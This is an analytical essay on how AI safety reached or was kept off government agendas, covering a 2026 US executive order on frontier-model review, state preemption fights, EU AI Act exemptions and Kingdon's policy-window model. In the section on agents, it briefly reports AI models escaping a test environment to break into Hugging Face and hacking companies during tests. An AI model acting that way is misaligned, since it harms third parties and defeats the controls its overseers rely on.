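In 2026 researchers had a rare chance to compare a policy a government published with the version it nearly published. On 21 May President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony, and somebody leaked the text. On 2 June he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409. Both versions set up a voluntary review of frontier models, which officials wanted because Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding security flaws. Reporters also spoke to many of the people involved, so outsiders know more about this episode than about almost any other attempt to narrow an AI policy in private.

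### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

In early May the White House was considering something stricter. Free Malaysia Today's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the White House might require government oversight of AI models before their release. One option was a formal government review, but some officials wanted only to see new models first, without the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

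On 6 May Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said that companies should release such models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a drug, so Hassett was describing a licensing system. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then posted that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Mitchell took this to mean that FDA-style approval was unlikely (*Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, 2026). By 8 May the draft order did not require government approval, according to Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026).

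### Who called the president, and when

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's AI and crypto czar until March and still advised the White House. *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of the Washington Post's account, reports that officials briefed him on the order in the week of the signing, and that he told them he could live with it, though he wanted a shorter review. Sacks then warned Trump that the reviews would slow American companies, help China and turn into licensing in practice, perhaps under a later president. The officials who had drafted the order replied that 90 days was a maximum, that minor updates would not have to wait, and that the order would not bind later presidents.

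The main accounts agree that Sacks helped stop the signing. They disagree about the roles of Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. Semafor reported that all three men persuaded the White House to call it off. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* gave more weight to Trump himself, who "just hates regulation", according to one source. Kahn's Fortune article, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026), described a campaign that Sacks led.

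| Account | Who stopped the signing | When Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump | Developers in favour of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, who appealed to sympathetic officials | No time given | OpenAI |
| Axios | Mainly Trump, with Sacks also strongly opposed | Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | None named |
| Kahn | Sacks, with similar calls from the other two | As part of the last-minute campaign | OpenAI and Anthropic |
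| *Silicon override* | Sacks and other industry leaders | On Thursday afternoon, according to one source | None named |

Trump told reporters on Thursday morning that he had postponed the order, so anyone who first spoke to him that afternoon cannot have caused the postponement. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Musk denied causing it and wrote that he still did not know what was in the order, while Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Both had reason to deny responsibility, but one of the Post's sources also said that the calls came after the postponement. According to that source, Trump then told his staff that the order could not move forward, so Musk and Zuckerberg may have prolonged a delay they did not start.

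The four accounts are also not independent of one another. Kahn attributes Sacks's call to "press accounts", and nearly everyone who spoke to the other reporters did so anonymously. Some of the sources for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* gave a more mundane explanation, saying that several chief executives could not get to the ceremony.

Sacks probably made a difference, but he was also lucky in Barry's sense, because he was asking a president who disliked regulation not to regulate. The AI industry as a whole did not stop the order, since OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly supported it. The two executives whom reporters named as opponents both ran competitors of those two companies.

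### What changed in twelve days

Gizmodo published the full leaked draft in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, so anyone can compare it with the signed text in the Federal Register.

| Section | Leaked draft, May | Signed order, 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Credits American leadership partly to a refusal to over-regulate | Same |
| 2. Government cyber defences | New directives, hiring, and a clearinghouse for software flaws | Same, apart from small edits |
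| 3. Officials consulted on frontier models | Include the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Include the Secretary of Commerce, acting through that director |
| 3(a). Classified tests | Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count | Same |
| 3(b). Early access | Up to 90 days before release to "other trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before |
| 3(c). Licensing | Does not authorise any mandatory licensing | Same wording |
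| 4. Crime | Priority for prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Same priority |

According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the two notable differences between the texts were the shorter window and the mention of the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department had been arguing with the intelligence agencies over who should test models, so someone at Commerce may have asked for the second change. Both texts count the window back from the release to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Many news accounts instead count back from public release, so the public might have to wait longer than those accounts imply.

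*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that Sacks had secured the 30 days and a voluntary framework, and that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause on licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and contained the same clause, word for word. Sacks and Baasch may have won the clause before the draft leaked, or the source may have credited them with text that was there anyway.

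Sacks praised the signed order because it "expressly forbids" new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). By that reading, the draft he had helped to stop also forbade it. His fear that a voluntary review would become compulsory applied equally to both. The length of the window may have mattered more to him than he admitted, or he may have been making the best of a defeat. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at BGR, thought Sacks had "lost the war" despite winning the battle over the delay.

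Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that they could not put it off forever. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, though some companies had asked for 14.

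The opponents therefore got a 12-day delay and a window 60 days shorter. Even that may overstate their effect, because Sacks had asked for a shorter window before he called Trump and might have got one without stopping the ceremony. The practical difference could be smaller still. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that most of the major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

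### Was it a nondecision?

A nondecision stops a demand from becoming an issue that officials must decide. Voluntary review doesn't fit this definition because it reached the president, who refused to sign one version and then signed another. The public learned of these decisions quickly because the White House had invited executives to watch. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) object in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the government had no reliable process for settling policy disagreements, so the outcome depended on who had spoken to the president last. This is a good criticism of how Trump decided, which is a separate question from whether the proposal reached him.

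Mandatory licensing is a better candidate, because people clearly wanted it and it never reached Trump in a text he could sign. Hassett had publicly proposed it. Shortly before the planned ceremony, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives asked him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll released the day after the postponement, 87 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. By then, the draft had disclaimed licensing.

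Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the drafters expected critics to call voluntary review a disguised form of licensing, and wrote section 3(c) to answer them. This is probably right, but it shows only that the drafters wanted to protect voluntary review, not that they would have proposed licensing if they had expected no opposition from companies.

There are at least three other explanations. CSIS reports that the technology industry and other parts of the White House opposed Hassett's idea, so officials did not need to guess how people would react. Some officials never wanted the power to block a model. Trump would also have needed a legal basis to make companies seek approval, and critics had already accused Biden of stretching a defence law just to make them report.

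Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, writes that officials rewrote the order to forbid mandatory licensing, which implies an earlier draft without that clause. That draft could help to settle whether a real proposal was blocked. If it required approval, somebody removed the requirement, and the next step would be to ask who and why. If it was also voluntary, the new clause only added reassurance.

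The clause is also weaker than its admirers and critics suggest. It prevents anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or a president from relying on some other power. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored a bill that summer to put oversight of frontier models under a civilian agency, so the broader question was still open in Congress.

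Opponents of government control over model releases had kept the word "licensing" out of the order, but in practice the government was already restricting one company's models. The White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model.

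### What a quieter version leaves behind

If Sacks had asked for a 30-day window at the start of May and the drafters had agreed, Trump could have signed the same order at the first ceremony. There would have been no cancelled invitations, no angry officials talking to reporters and probably no leaked draft showing a 90-day window. A researcher would see an order that allowed 30 days and an adviser who liked it, and would have no reason to think that anyone had wanted a longer window.

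Something similar happened two months later. The order had given officials until 1 August to design the details of the review in a separate framework. They met the deadline, but the White House would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

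Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports some of the framework's contents, as described by people familiar with it. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, which companies run themselves without releasing the weights. The signed order makes no such distinction, so somebody added it between June and August. The three companies that commented all sell closed models, but this shows only that they had a chance to push for the distinction. They might have preferred the government to review open models too, since those compete with theirs. Officials may also have seen little point in a confidential preview of a model that its developer was about to release publicly.

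The records that would help are still unavailable. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under freedom-of-information law and received 132 pages in September, which revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group. The public learned more from the May leak than from the lawsuit.

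### Stopping the states

Some federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 a House committee approved a budget provision that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Consumer and civil rights groups objected in a letter to Congress that states were protecting people in hiring, housing, healthcare and policing (National Consumer Law Center, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

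A moratorium is a very direct way to control an agenda, because it takes the subject away from fifty state legislatures and leaves open what the rules should be. But its supporters had to put it to an open vote, and they lost. Dahl's method, which looks at who wins open decisions, would easily capture that defeat. The margin exaggerates the opposition, though, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican collapsed.

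Supporters then tried other routes. Within weeks, opponents wrote to Trump about reports that his AI Action Plan would override state laws (Demand Progress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, an executive order he signed on 11 December told federal agencies to challenge such laws. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states, and states with laws the administration disliked could lose some federal broadband money. The following month, a coalition organised by Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group, argued that a temporary ban would give Congress room to write a national framework while existing laws continued to apply. In March the White House sent Congress its own proposals for a single national standard.

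The claim that these efforts kept AI rules off state agendas easily passes the demand test, since legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills, and the mechanism is also public. But Frey's warning against confusing attempts with successes applies here, because states still passed AI laws. California passed SB 53 after the moratorium failed, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the December order, and Illinois passed its audit law the next summer.

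If the order worked, it probably did so by discouraging legislators from introducing bills. Researchers could look for this by comparing places, as Crenson did. If fear of losing broadband money held legislators back, states with more money at stake should have dropped or weakened more of their AI bills. Interviews with the bills' sponsors could show whether they dropped or weakened them because of the order or because they lacked the votes.

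One report suggests that the threat was real but applied selectively. OpenAI was pressing for state rules in May 2026, and Semafor reported that the White House had given it a "green light" despite the December order. If so, a company's proposals could go ahead where a consumer group's might have met a lawsuit. It would be useful to know whether anyone else asked for the same permission and was refused.

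AI companies wanted different things from Washington. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to override state AI laws, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium that June. Opposition from the head of one of the largest AI companies makes it harder to blame the moratorium on the companies as a group.

### Company pressure in Brussels

In Europe, the companies mainly targeted the duties for general-purpose models. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the year before, arguing that they should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The final AI Act does not treat them that way. The Future of Life Institute and critics such as Timnit Gebru wanted the stricter approach, and OpenAI's written arguments are one possible reason it was not adopted.

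The rival explanation is also strong. A model with no single purpose fitted the high-risk rules badly, whether or not OpenAI objected. The drafters instead wrote separate duties for general-purpose models, so the subject stayed on the agenda in a different form.

Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those duties with codes of conduct. Cédric O was lobbying for the French company Mistral, and Germany also had a prominent developer, Aleph Alpha. A government that hopes to have a national champion in AI needs little persuading to protect it, so these companies may have been mostly lucky. A comparison with governments that had no such company would help test this, although Italy, which had no developer as prominent as Mistral, took the same side. The binding duties still became law, though the companies may have narrowed them.

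### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A critic could reasonably find this exemption strange in a law about dangerous AI, and might suspect that arms manufacturers or AI companies with defence contracts influenced it.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, already excluded systems made or used only for military purposes. In 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, added defence and national security to the exclusion. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 kept to the narrower military exclusion, but the final text followed the Council's. Governments therefore widened an exclusion that the Commission had written before any public negotiation over the Act began, and contractors who liked the result may have done nothing to bring it about.

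Governments also had a legal argument, because the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. This limit on the EU's legal power can explain part of the exclusion without anyone having suppressed the issue, but not all of it. In 2020, in a case about the data that telephone and internet companies must keep, the EU's highest court held that a country cannot escape EU law just by saying that a measure protects national security. So lawmakers could probably have put some duties on private companies that sell to security agencies.

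It is unclear whether anyone seriously asked for the EU's AI Act to cover military systems. The European Parliament had called for common rules on military AI in January 2021, and the Future of Life Institute had campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015, but the Parliament did not include military systems in its own version of the Act. Some people in Brussels wanted rules for military AI, but fewer tried to put them in this law. The widening of the exclusion to national security is a much stronger case of agenda control, because the drafts show which institution asked for it and which did not. Privately, the governments may have wanted to protect their police and spies from scrutiny as well as to respect the EU treaty.

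### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Opponents of the safety movement make the opposite accusation, that advocates and some AI companies use fear to shut out competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation against OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023, and Sacks made one against Anthropic in 2025. In May 2026 Sacks accepted that Mythos was a legitimate concern but accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using it to build a permanent bureaucracy in Washington.

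The economic reasoning is sound because many compliance costs are fixed. A $2 million safety report would take 10 per cent of annual revenue at a company that earns $20 million and 0.01 per cent at one that earns $20 billion. Rules can also be harder on companies that release open models, whatever their size. A company can withdraw a dangerous model that runs only on its own servers, but not after it has published the weights.

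The 2026 order gave critics two more reasons to worry. First, the government would help choose the trusted partners who get early access to new models. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the review, acknowledge that this is a way to pick winners and losers. Second, the framework stayed secret from everyone except the companies that officials chose to brief. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), those companies mostly did not include smaller and open-source developers. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Others thought that open developers might gain from being left out, because they would face fewer obstacles while catching up.

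Advocates reply that most of the rules they support are designed to apply to the largest companies. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only above $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic endorsed that bill. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would do better to oppose such exemptions. This reply is fair for laws with a revenue test but weaker for laws with only a compute threshold, because a young company with rich investors can cross that threshold before it earns much.

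The advocates' conduct over the secret framework is also hard to reconcile with the accusation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the think tanks that Matsakis linked to effective altruism, joined the Center for Democracy and Technology in leading a letter from more than 25 groups that asked the White House to publish the framework. Publication would help the developers who had not seen it, so if the group had wanted to shelter OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have done better to keep quiet.

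The motives of OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to judge. They reportedly supported the May draft, but they already shared models with the government, so it would have burdened them less than a company that did not. Either a sincere worry about cyberattacks or a wish to see rivals follow the same steps would explain their support. The motives of their opponents, Musk and Zuckerberg, are just as hard to judge. Both had models to release, and each might have believed that the order was bad for the country as well as for his company.

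Showing that a company used fear to exclude rivals would require the same kind of evidence that the tests require for any other claim, such as an internal memo recommending a rule because smaller developers could not afford it. Researchers could also watch what a company does when its interests conflict with its stated fears. For example, if a developer that had called for licensing began to release open models, researchers could check whether it still wanted those models to be licensed.

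A rule can also hurt open developers unintentionally. By Lukes's standard, its advocates would still bear some responsibility if a little enquiry would have revealed the problem, and open developers have complained so loudly since 2023 that nobody can claim not to have known. But an unintended side effect is different from the conspiracy that some critics allege, and it has a simpler remedy, which is to invite those developers to comment on the draft.

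## Timing: did events or advocates move the agenda?

Governments became much more interested in AI safety in 2023, lost interest by early 2025 and regained it in 2026. AI safety advocates campaigned throughout, so campaigning alone doesn't explain these changes well. It could still have mattered a great deal if officials listen only at certain moments and advocates influence what they hear then.

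### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is the best-known account of such moments. After 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, he concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, in three "streams". Officials notice problems through statistics, complaints about existing programmes, and sudden, public "focusing events". Specialists revise their proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. Political conditions change with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

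Policy tends to move when the three streams meet, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. A window often closes before anyone could write a workable proposal, so it mostly helps people who already have one. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs, and noticed that many of them start with a favourite solution and look for a problem to attach it to. An advocate who has spent three years on a plan for testing AI models can send it to a minister the morning after an accident. The accident would explain most of the minister's interest, but the advocate may deserve much of the credit if the government adopts testing.

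Kingdon also thought focusing events seldom do much by themselves. They usually reinforce a worry that people already have, or serve as an early warning that officials then check against other evidence.

If advocacy alone moved the agenda, officials' attention would roughly follow the amount of campaigning, perhaps after a delay. If events alone did, attention would jump after an event and officials would then work out new proposals. If both did, attention would jump after an event, but officials would adopt proposals that advocates had already made. The date a proposal was first made is therefore often more informative than the date officials adopted it.

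### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

| Date | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Official act | Britain's AI strategy says the government takes the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously |
| 30 November 2022 | Event | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | Event | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Campaign | The Future of Life Institute's open letter asks for a six-month pause in training more powerful models |
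| 29 March 2023 | Official act | A British white paper proposes no new AI regulator and no immediate legislation |
| 24 May 2023 | Official act | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May 2023 | Campaign | The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction |
| 7 June 2023 | Official act | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
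| 1–2 November 2023 | Official act | 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration at Bletchley Park; Britain and the US announce AI safety institutes |

Advocacy alone doesn't explain these dates well. Advocates had been warning about advanced AI for years, and by 2021 the British government was repeating their concern in an official strategy, but it didn't call a summit until after ChatGPT was released.

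ChatGPT's release explains the timing much better, but not what governments chose to worry about. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT over privacy. China proposed rules requiring AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". The US Senate held nine forums on AI in 2023, and their subjects included jobs, elections and copyright as well as "doomsday scenarios", according to Fortune (2023). Britain organised a summit focused on extreme risks from the most capable models.

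Some of these differences come from the institutions involved, since a data protection authority can only enforce data protection law. Britain's choice may also partly reflect whom Sunak spoke to. But the heads of all three companies he met in May signed the extinction statement a few days later, so we cannot separate the companies' influence from the advocates' by dates alone. Sunak also had a political reason to want a summit, because it gave Britain a leading role in a field dominated by American companies.

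No government imposed the pause that the March 2023 letter asked for. The AI safety institutes were closer to the government monitoring that Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark had proposed in 2021. That proposal predated ChatGPT, as Kingdon's model would predict, but a minister could also have thought of testing AI systems independently after using a chatbot.

Officials sometimes react to an event before it happens. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to regulate AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* reports that Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues knew he would and had already begun to form a group. A researcher looking only at the dates would wrongly rule out any connection between his request and the group.

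### Paris without "safety"

| Date | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Official act | The second summit is called the AI Seoul Summit; companies make safety commitments there |
| September 2024 | Official act | France is already calling the third one the AI Action Summit |
| 5 November 2024 | Event | Donald Trump wins the US election |
| 20 January 2025 | Event | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a model that rivals leading American ones |
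| 29 January 2025 | Campaign and official act | Scientists publish an international report on AI safety that governments had commissioned |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Official act | The Paris summit; Britain and the US decline to sign its declaration |
| 14 February 2025 | Official act | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | Official act | The US renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

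Several of the changes came before Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, which people often treat as the turning point. Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that Vance said there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety". The word "safety" was already gone from the summit's title by Seoul, and France had chosen "Action" before the American election. In December, Axios (2024) reported that Senator Ted Cruz was blocking several AI measures, including one to authorise the American institute, although it had industry support and backers in both parties. Cruz saw them as an extension of President Biden's approach to regulation.

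Advocates were still active, and some met in Paris for a conference on safe AI just days before the summit. Members of Congress were also still introducing AI safety bills that year (Roll Call, 2025), so some officials remained interested.

Whittlestone, by then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests three possible reasons for the decline: changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition. A change of government fits the United States much better than Britain, where Labour had been in office for seven months when it renamed the British institute, and had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its manifesto. DeepSeek's release fits the third reason. It was also a focusing event, but it drew attention to the risk of losing a race with China rather than the risk of losing control of AI.

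Less safety work also stopped than the new names suggest. Both institutes continued to test models. The British one said it would focus on serious risks with security implications rather than on bias or freedom of speech, so people worried about discrimination arguably lost more than those worried about catastrophe. Compute thresholds also survived in state law.

Whittlestone advised advocates to make better arguments, look for policies that genuinely served other goals, and have policies ready for when an AI failure or a startling new capability revived interest. Preparing policies in advance resembles what Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do. One of Whittlestone's examples of a possible incident was a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

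### Mythos and the agents that broke out

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, and within weeks the White House was working on what became the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409. In June the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, lifted them by the end of the month, and asked OpenAI to limit a new release to vetted partners, according to Tech Policy Press's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

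This is the best evidence from any of the three periods that an event changed official attention. The same president and vice president had dismissed AI safety a year earlier, and advocates had been making similar arguments all along. The main change was in what AI could do.

Even some advocates accept that events mattered more. Charbel-Raphael Segerie wrote on 1 July that Mythos and "the Department of War incidents" had raised awareness much more than any open letter so far. The incidents he meant are probably those of a dispute in February. *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame 2026) reports that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude model without restrictions, and that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

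Segerie prefers private advice to public campaigns, so the comparison suits his argument. But he also started an international appeal for AI red lines, so the concession somewhat undercuts his own work. He then qualified it, saying that after Mythos people had changed their minds about cyberattacks but not yet about biological risks or loss of control. Officials had learned much more about the danger the model demonstrated than about the others advocates had been describing.

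Later that month, AI agents gave officials a reason to think about loss of control. Most of the following dates come from *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Event | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, discloses a break-in |
| 21 July | Event | OpenAI says its models did it after escaping a test environment |
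| 21 July | Official act | Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing models and reporting incidents |
| 23 July | Official act | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 28 July | Campaign | More than 1,000 employees of AI companies publish a letter saying society may need the option to "buy time" |
| 30 July | Event | Anthropic discloses that its models hacked three companies during tests |
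| 31 July | Campaign | Watchdog groups ask Congress to investigate the Hugging Face incident |
| 10 September | Official act | Senator Josh Hawley sends OpenAI questions for an inquiry into the incident |

Warner introduced his bill on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, so he must have begun drafting it before the admission. Several other proposals that politicians promoted after the incidents were even older.

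| Proposal in summer or autumn 2026 | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran's requirement for a kill switch | A shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047 (2024) |
| Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal's bill to test for loss of control, among other risks | The same bill, introduced in September 2025 |
| Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act | Their 269-page discussion draft, published in June |
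| The Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Cruz and John Thune | A Klobuchar and Thune bill from the previous Congress |

This pattern fits Kingdon's model well. The first case also has a visible link to advocates, because the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of SB 1047's official sponsors. That group had backed a shutdown requirement two years before a company admitted that its model had escaped from a test. Still, an off switch is an obvious idea, so Lieu could have thought of it without reading the Californian bill.

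Hawley's inquiry is harder to explain because it followed several possible triggers. The break-in had happened eight weeks earlier, the watchdogs had made their request six weeks earlier, and an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned two days earlier. The Senate had also been in recess for much of the summer. Hawley's letter referred to "incidents of AI models going rogue", which suggests that the break-ins prompted the inquiry, but the resignation may explain why he wrote that week.

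### A resignation and a Senate bill

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon posted that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon had quit after four months and given up equity in the company to raise the alarm. Dozens of members of Congress then called for action.

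Two days later, Semafor reported on a bill that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) summarised the report as saying that the resignation had largely motivated the bill. But Semafor's article, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), described lawmakers as "jolted awake" by the resignation and the bill as already "in-the-works".

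Earlier reports confirm that the talks began before Coxon's resignation. In July, Cruz was reportedly hoping for a committee session on AI bills at the end of the month (Duball, 2026). By early August, he had postponed work on a frontier AI bill until after the summer recess while senators negotiated over mandatory testing and government oversight, according to Franklin Square Tech Weekly, a lobbying firm's newsletter. So the senators had been negotiating for at least five weeks before Coxon's post and had already planned to return to the bill in September, though the resignation may have added urgency.

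In another misleading coincidence, California's governor signed two AI safety laws on 9 September, the day after the post. The legislature had already passed both, so the resignation cannot have prompted the legislation.

The urgency in the Senate did not last. Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) reported that by 14 September OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the bill would let companies police themselves. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Trump called the issue a "hoax". Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch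 that week, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the November election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted. Safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

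Later that month the senators were close to proposing their own bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and opposed giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed by Newsquawk. After the election, Dille (2026) noted in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats will take over the majority in January. Several Democrats had already promised to make AI a priority in the new Congress, so the senators' bill may have a better chance then, or a stricter one may replace it.

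Kingdon's model can describe all of this, but a little too easily. A researcher can say that the Senate didn't pass a bill in September because political conditions were wrong, but could have said that the window was open if it had passed one. The model is more useful for deciding what to look for than for predicting what will happen.

The clearest official response to the resignation was a request for a new committee. Senator Ruben Gallego's office explicitly linked the request to Coxon's warning in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. But not everyone who supported a committee was persuaded by the warning. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong but still backed a select committee, because it would save the lawmaker's staff from having to learn about AI.

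Coxon's resignation was also an act of advocacy, since the researcher quit to warn the public. Classifying it as an "event" and the July letters as "campaigns" gives advocates too little credit. Companies can also create focusing events deliberately. Anthropic decided when to announce Mythos and how to describe it, and somebody briefed the administration about what it could do.

### Who decides what an event means?

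Defenders of the advocates can concede that events drew officials' attention but argue that earlier advocacy influenced what officials learned from them. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, because people drew conflicting lessons from it. Warner wanted testing and Lieu wanted a kill switch. Nvidia and its partners pointed out that Hugging Face had contained the attack using a Chinese model with openly available weights, and argued that defenders need more open tools. House Speaker Mike Johnson, responding to the wider alarm in September, said that companies could regulate themselves.

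The political scientist Thomas Birkland found something similar in his 1990s research on American disasters. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers who had long worked on the problem steered congressional hearings towards preventing future damage. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, and hearings about them dealt more with relief. Both kinds of disaster got Congress's attention, but whether experts had organised beforehand affected what Congress discussed.

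After Mythos, officials worried about hacking because Mythos was good at it. Advocates had also warned for years about engineered pathogens, but by Segerie's account officials still had not changed their minds about those. Advocates may influence which remedy officials choose once they have seen a danger, but advocates seem to have much less control over which dangers officials see.

Advocates also compete with everyone else who has a proposal ready. OpenAI used the same policy window on 9 September, when it emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation. When the government wanted models tested in 2026, it could turn to an institute it had founded in 2023. Advocates deserve some credit if they helped create that institute, but the civil servants who kept it running through the lean years probably do too.

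### Why three episodes are too few

| Episode | Advocates already active | Major event suggesting danger | Official attention to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Yes | Yes | Rose |
| 2025 | Yes | No | Fell |
| 2026 | Yes | Yes | Rose |

The second row is evidence that advocacy alone is not enough. But we can't judge from the table whether events alone are enough, because advocates were active in every case. That would take an event in a place where nobody had campaigned. Italy in 2023 comes fairly close, since it had few AI safety advocates and its officials responded to ChatGPT by asking about personal data. However, those officials worked for a privacy regulator, which would probably have asked about personal data anyway.

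The episodes also aren't independent. Officials who heard advocates' arguments in 2023 may have ignored them in 2025 and remembered them when Mythos appeared, so what looked like luck for the advocates in 2026 may have partly resulted from their earlier work.

Another problem with choosing episodes where attention changed is that it leaves out events that had little effect on attention. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Congress asked some questions, but far fewer proposals followed than in July 2026. A theory that events drive attention should explain why this one had so much less effect.

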